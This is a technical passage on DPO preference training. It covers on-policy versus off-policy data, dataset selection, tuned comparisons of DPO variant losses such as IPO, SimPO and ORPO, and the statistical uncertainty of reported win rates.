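Fresh samples from the policy help most when probability drifts to unseen responses. The displaced policy in the running example answers C 94% of the time. About 9% of the pairs sampled from it would compare A with C, so the labels would soon show that C is worse. On-policy rejected responses also start out fairly likely, which weakens the squeezing effect.

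On-policy data don't help with every failure. Two samples from one model are often similar, which makes displacement worse. Displacement occurred in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues even though the model had written both responses. A pair with a single label also still has an infinite target margin, wherever the responses came from. Making the rejected response more likely does reduce DPO's gradient with respect to that response's probability, but that gradient doesn't determine the parameter updates.

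### Four combinations of sources

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of on-policy data on mathematics problems. For the on-policy data, their Baichuan2-33B model generated eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst, giving 5,826 pairs. For the off-policy data, they used the dataset's own solutions as preferred responses and answers from a weaker Qwen model as rejected ones. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5 on two test sets, MATH* and SuperCLUE-Math. The table gives the average share of answers with full marks, and the change in log-probability per token for the 13-billion-parameter model.

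| Preferred from | Rejected from | 13B, full marks | 33B, full marks | Preferred, change (13B) | Rejected, change (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% | | |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 37.1% | 47.5% | −0.050 | −0.059 |
| Dataset | Baichuan | 32.9% | 44.2% | +0.051 | −0.306 |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% | +0.068 | −0.174 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% | +0.085 | −0.116 |

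On-policy pairs gave the best result at both sizes. Fully off-policy pairs made the 13B model noticeably worse, but they improved the 33B model, bringing it within a point of the on-policy result.

The 13B averages contain a weighting error. They match the separate test scores only if the weights for the 2,000 MATH* questions and the 1,072 SuperCLUE-Math questions are swapped. The 33B averages use the right weights. With the correct weights, the 13B model scores 20.1% before DPO, 23.6% with on-policy pairs and 15.9% with fully off-policy ones. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the four combinations.

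The 13B experiment was also not truly on-policy, because it reused answers from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues justify this by noting that both models learned from the same data. But the 13B model gave the preferred answers an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model that wrote them. Some of the 13B model's gain could therefore come from imitating a stronger model. The 33B experiment is a better test because that model used its own answers, and it showed a smaller effect.

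Yan and colleagues attribute the success of on-policy data to the slow decline in the likelihood of the rejected responses. That decline was slowest with on-policy pairs, but among the other three combinations at 13B, a slower decline went with a lower score. The likelihood of the preferred responses was no better a guide to the score, since it fell only with on-policy pairs, which scored best. Differences in quality and style between the sources may matter more. If the preferred responses are textbook solutions and the rejected ones come from a chatbot, the policy can lower its loss by learning to recognise textbook style.

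In the same paper, DPO, Flex-DPO, IPO and SLiC differed by 0.8 points on MATH* and 1.5 points on SuperCLUE-Math when used on the 33B model with on-policy pairs. Changing the data sources while keeping DPO produced ranges of 1.7 and 8.0 points. The MATH* scores have a standard error of about one point, so only the 8-point range on SuperCLUE-Math is clearly larger than the noise.

### Better responses and repeated rounds

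A response's chance of gaining probability depends on which other responses the data compare it with. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO step pushes a response up if it wins its comparisons more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. At the start of training, they predict 50% for every pair. In the running example, B gets no push if the data compare it only with C, but a downward push if they compare it with A. Mediocre responses therefore do better when the data leave out the best ones.

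The result treats each response separately, but a real network does not. In an experiment, one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as predicted. It also made a response similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. After one step on many pairs together, many preferred responses had become less likely. Kim and colleagues conclude that displacement comes partly from updates on other, related responses.

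Kim and colleagues also analyse best-of-K sampling, which pairs the best of K samples with one ordinary sample. In a simplified linear model, the average distance between the two responses limits the size of the gradient. Best-of-K increases that distance when the model is far from its target but reduces it near the target. There, with large K, the distance is about 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for two ordinary samples. They miss this reduction because the value they use for ordinary sampling is half of what their own formula gives.

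Repeating DPO with fresh data also changes what counts as the optimum. In their online version, each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model. If every round reaches its RLHF optimum, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(t r(y)/β)

which is the optimum for the original reference model with a penalty of β/t. In the running example, two rounds at β = 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, the same as one round at β = 0.5. The policy can therefore move ever further from its starting point without overshooting in any single round.

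Kim and colleagues tested better data on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They replaced UltraFeedback's preferred responses with the model's own best samples, as ranked by a reward model, and the resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. A second round, with samples from the improved policy, raised the win rate to 58.6%, but the second policy had also had more training.

### Choosing the dataset

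In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with one DPO recipe on five open preference datasets. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.1 on 14 benchmarks before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was 72.5 before DPO and between 69.9 and 80.4 afterwards. A dataset of programming pairs raised the HumanEval coding score from 57.9 to 70.7 but cut the ARC-Challenge science score from 55.0 to 45.1. The datasets differ in size and subject as well as quality, so these ranges show how much the choice of dataset matters but not why.

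A separate reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels in four of the datasets. Some of those labels are probably wrong, and others may be for pairs that people would disagree about. DPO can learn false or exaggerated preferences from both kinds. Djuhera and colleagues used the reward model's judgments, along with ratings of prompt quality, to select a mixture from all five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks.

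### Eight losses with the same search

The most thorough comparison of losses is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They ran a separate supervised stage before training with each loss, then searched over at least six values of β and, in most cases, three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. For DPO on the Llama models, β ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

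The comparison includes pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on s_w − s_l, the difference between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, where a score can be a log-ratio or log-odds, for example. A pointwise loss has separate terms for s_w and s_l, so it also controls the level of each score. DPO, IPO and SimPO are pairwise, and so is ORPO once its supervised term moves to the earlier stage. APO-Zero, NCA, ASFT and Cal-DPO are pointwise, though Cal-DPO also keeps a pairwise term.

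The chat columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama models trained on UltraFeedback. The mathematics columns give average accuracy on six tests for Qwen2.5 models. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
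| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Among the pairwise losses, the largest gap is 1.5 points in chat and 1.3 points in mathematics. At 8B, each of them raises the starting model's score by at least 16 points, so using preference training at all matters far more than the choice of pairwise loss. The pointwise losses score lower than the pairwise ones in the 8B chat test and the 14B mathematics test, but the two groups differ little in the other two columns. On an easier summarisation task, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons.

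Keeping the preferred response's probability from falling evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. Cal-DPO, which penalises a fall in both scores, clearly beat DPO in its own paper, but after this search it trailed DPO by 3.6 points in the 8B chat test and 1.8 in the 14B mathematics test.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on adjusting the average score for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking of responses. In a toy network, pointwise and pairwise losses performed equally well on data without such prompt-level differences. With these differences added, pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, and the gap vanished in networks large enough to learn both the averages and the ranking. The explanation fits the table, but the toy experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in an 8-billion-parameter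 model.

The score inside the loss can matter too. A version based on the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) instead of its logarithm reached only 28.4% in pairwise form on the 14B mathematics test, over four points below DPO.

The search was not perfectly even, because SimPO had only one learning rate in the 8B chat test, though it had seven values of β. Each chat score is also the best from its grid, selected on the same benchmark that the table reports, so luck raises all of them somewhat. ORPO has the highest 8B score, but its three best settings averaged 25.7, below DPO's 26.2.

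### Why tuned losses behave alike

The best values of β help explain why a finite target made so little difference. In the 8B chat test, DPO did best at β = 0.003, where the RLHF optimum for a pair with 80% agreement is a log-ratio gap of ln 4/0.003, or about 460. IPO did best at β = 0.001, where its target gap, 1/(2β), is 500. In the summarisation experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the average gap at the end of DPO training was 73. With the best values of β from the chat test, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is still 89% of its initial size for DPO at a gap of 73, and 85% for IPO.

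Over that range, both losses are nearly linear. The optimiser makes almost the same updates with either, and the learning rate and length of training determine where the policy ends up. DPO then stops far short of its nominal optimum, even for pairs with several labels. Kruzhilov describes the limiting case, a rescaled DPO loss that becomes exactly linear at β = 0, and considers it useful but less regularised than ordinary DPO.

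The agreement may not hold in longer runs or at larger β, where the curves separate. The best β also varied with the task. DPO did best at 0.05 for summarisation and at 0.1 for mathematics with the 7B model, so 0.003 is not a general recommendation.

Published values of β also depend on length normalisation. Djuhera and colleagues mostly used β = 5 with log-ratios averaged over tokens, following the recipe of the open Tülu 3 models. For 500-token responses, this corresponds to β = 0.01 in ordinary DPO.

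### Baselines without tuning

A new loss can look better than DPO simply because its developers tuned it more carefully. Using the same β and learning rate for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair, because β can affect update size differently in each loss.

In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, most of the apparent difference between ORPO and DPO came from the training procedure around the losses. With Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original one-stage form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO after supervised fine-tuning scored 23.4%. ORPO reached 24.1% when it also started from a fine-tuned model and dropped its own supervised term. For ASFT, adding and tuning a β constant raised the summarisation win rate by 43.4 points.

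Papers that propose new methods often report much wider gaps. In one setting of *ConfPO* (2025), SimPO has a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% and IPO has 13.2%. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its method beats every baseline by about six points on Llama-3-8B, while the older alternatives CPO and KTO often fail to beat DPO. These gaps could be real for the models and data involved, but repeated claims of this size are hard to reconcile with the small differences between pairwise losses tuned with the same search.

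*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K and five random seeds per method. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple tests, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. Li used default settings instead of tuning each method. SimPO ran at β = 0.1, whereas its best β values in tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues ranged from 0.5 to 20.

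The study also had too little statistical power to show that the losses are equivalent. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With five runs per method and a similar spread for the variant, the variant's score would need to differ from DPO's by about six points to be significant. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points and DPO-Positive's of 3.9 were too small. A software fault also kept the order of the data the same for every seed, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs.

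After fixing the fault, Li reran some of the methods with three seeds. IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. At 7 billion parameters, however, DPO scored 83.9% and IPO 81.4%, and SimPO went from last place to first with 85.8%. The reversal is a good reason not to choose a loss for a large model based on tests on a small one, though most of the 7B results had no genuine repeats.

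### What a 55% win rate can show

If a new method wins 55% of 500 comparisons with DPO, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%. With 256 comparisons, the interval would include 50%. Both of SPO's win rates over DPO were close to 55%.

The interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, but training the same method again with another seed gives a different model. If changing the seed typically shifts the win rate by 2 points, the combined standard error for 500 comparisons is 3.0 points, and 55% is no longer clearly better than an even split. Reducing the uncertainty from the seed requires more training runs, because adding prompts doesn't affect it.

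Selecting the best setting raises the win rate further. If ten versions of a method are all exactly as good as DPO and their errors are independent, the best of them will win about 53.4% of 500 comparisons against DPO on average. Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another avoids this bias.

A single judge can also make the same mistake on every prompt, such as favouring longer answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a second benchmark, MT-Bench, with different questions and a different judge, the language model Kimi K2.5. At 8B, the pairwise losses still did better than the pointwise ones, but IPO dropped from second place among the pairwise losses to last.
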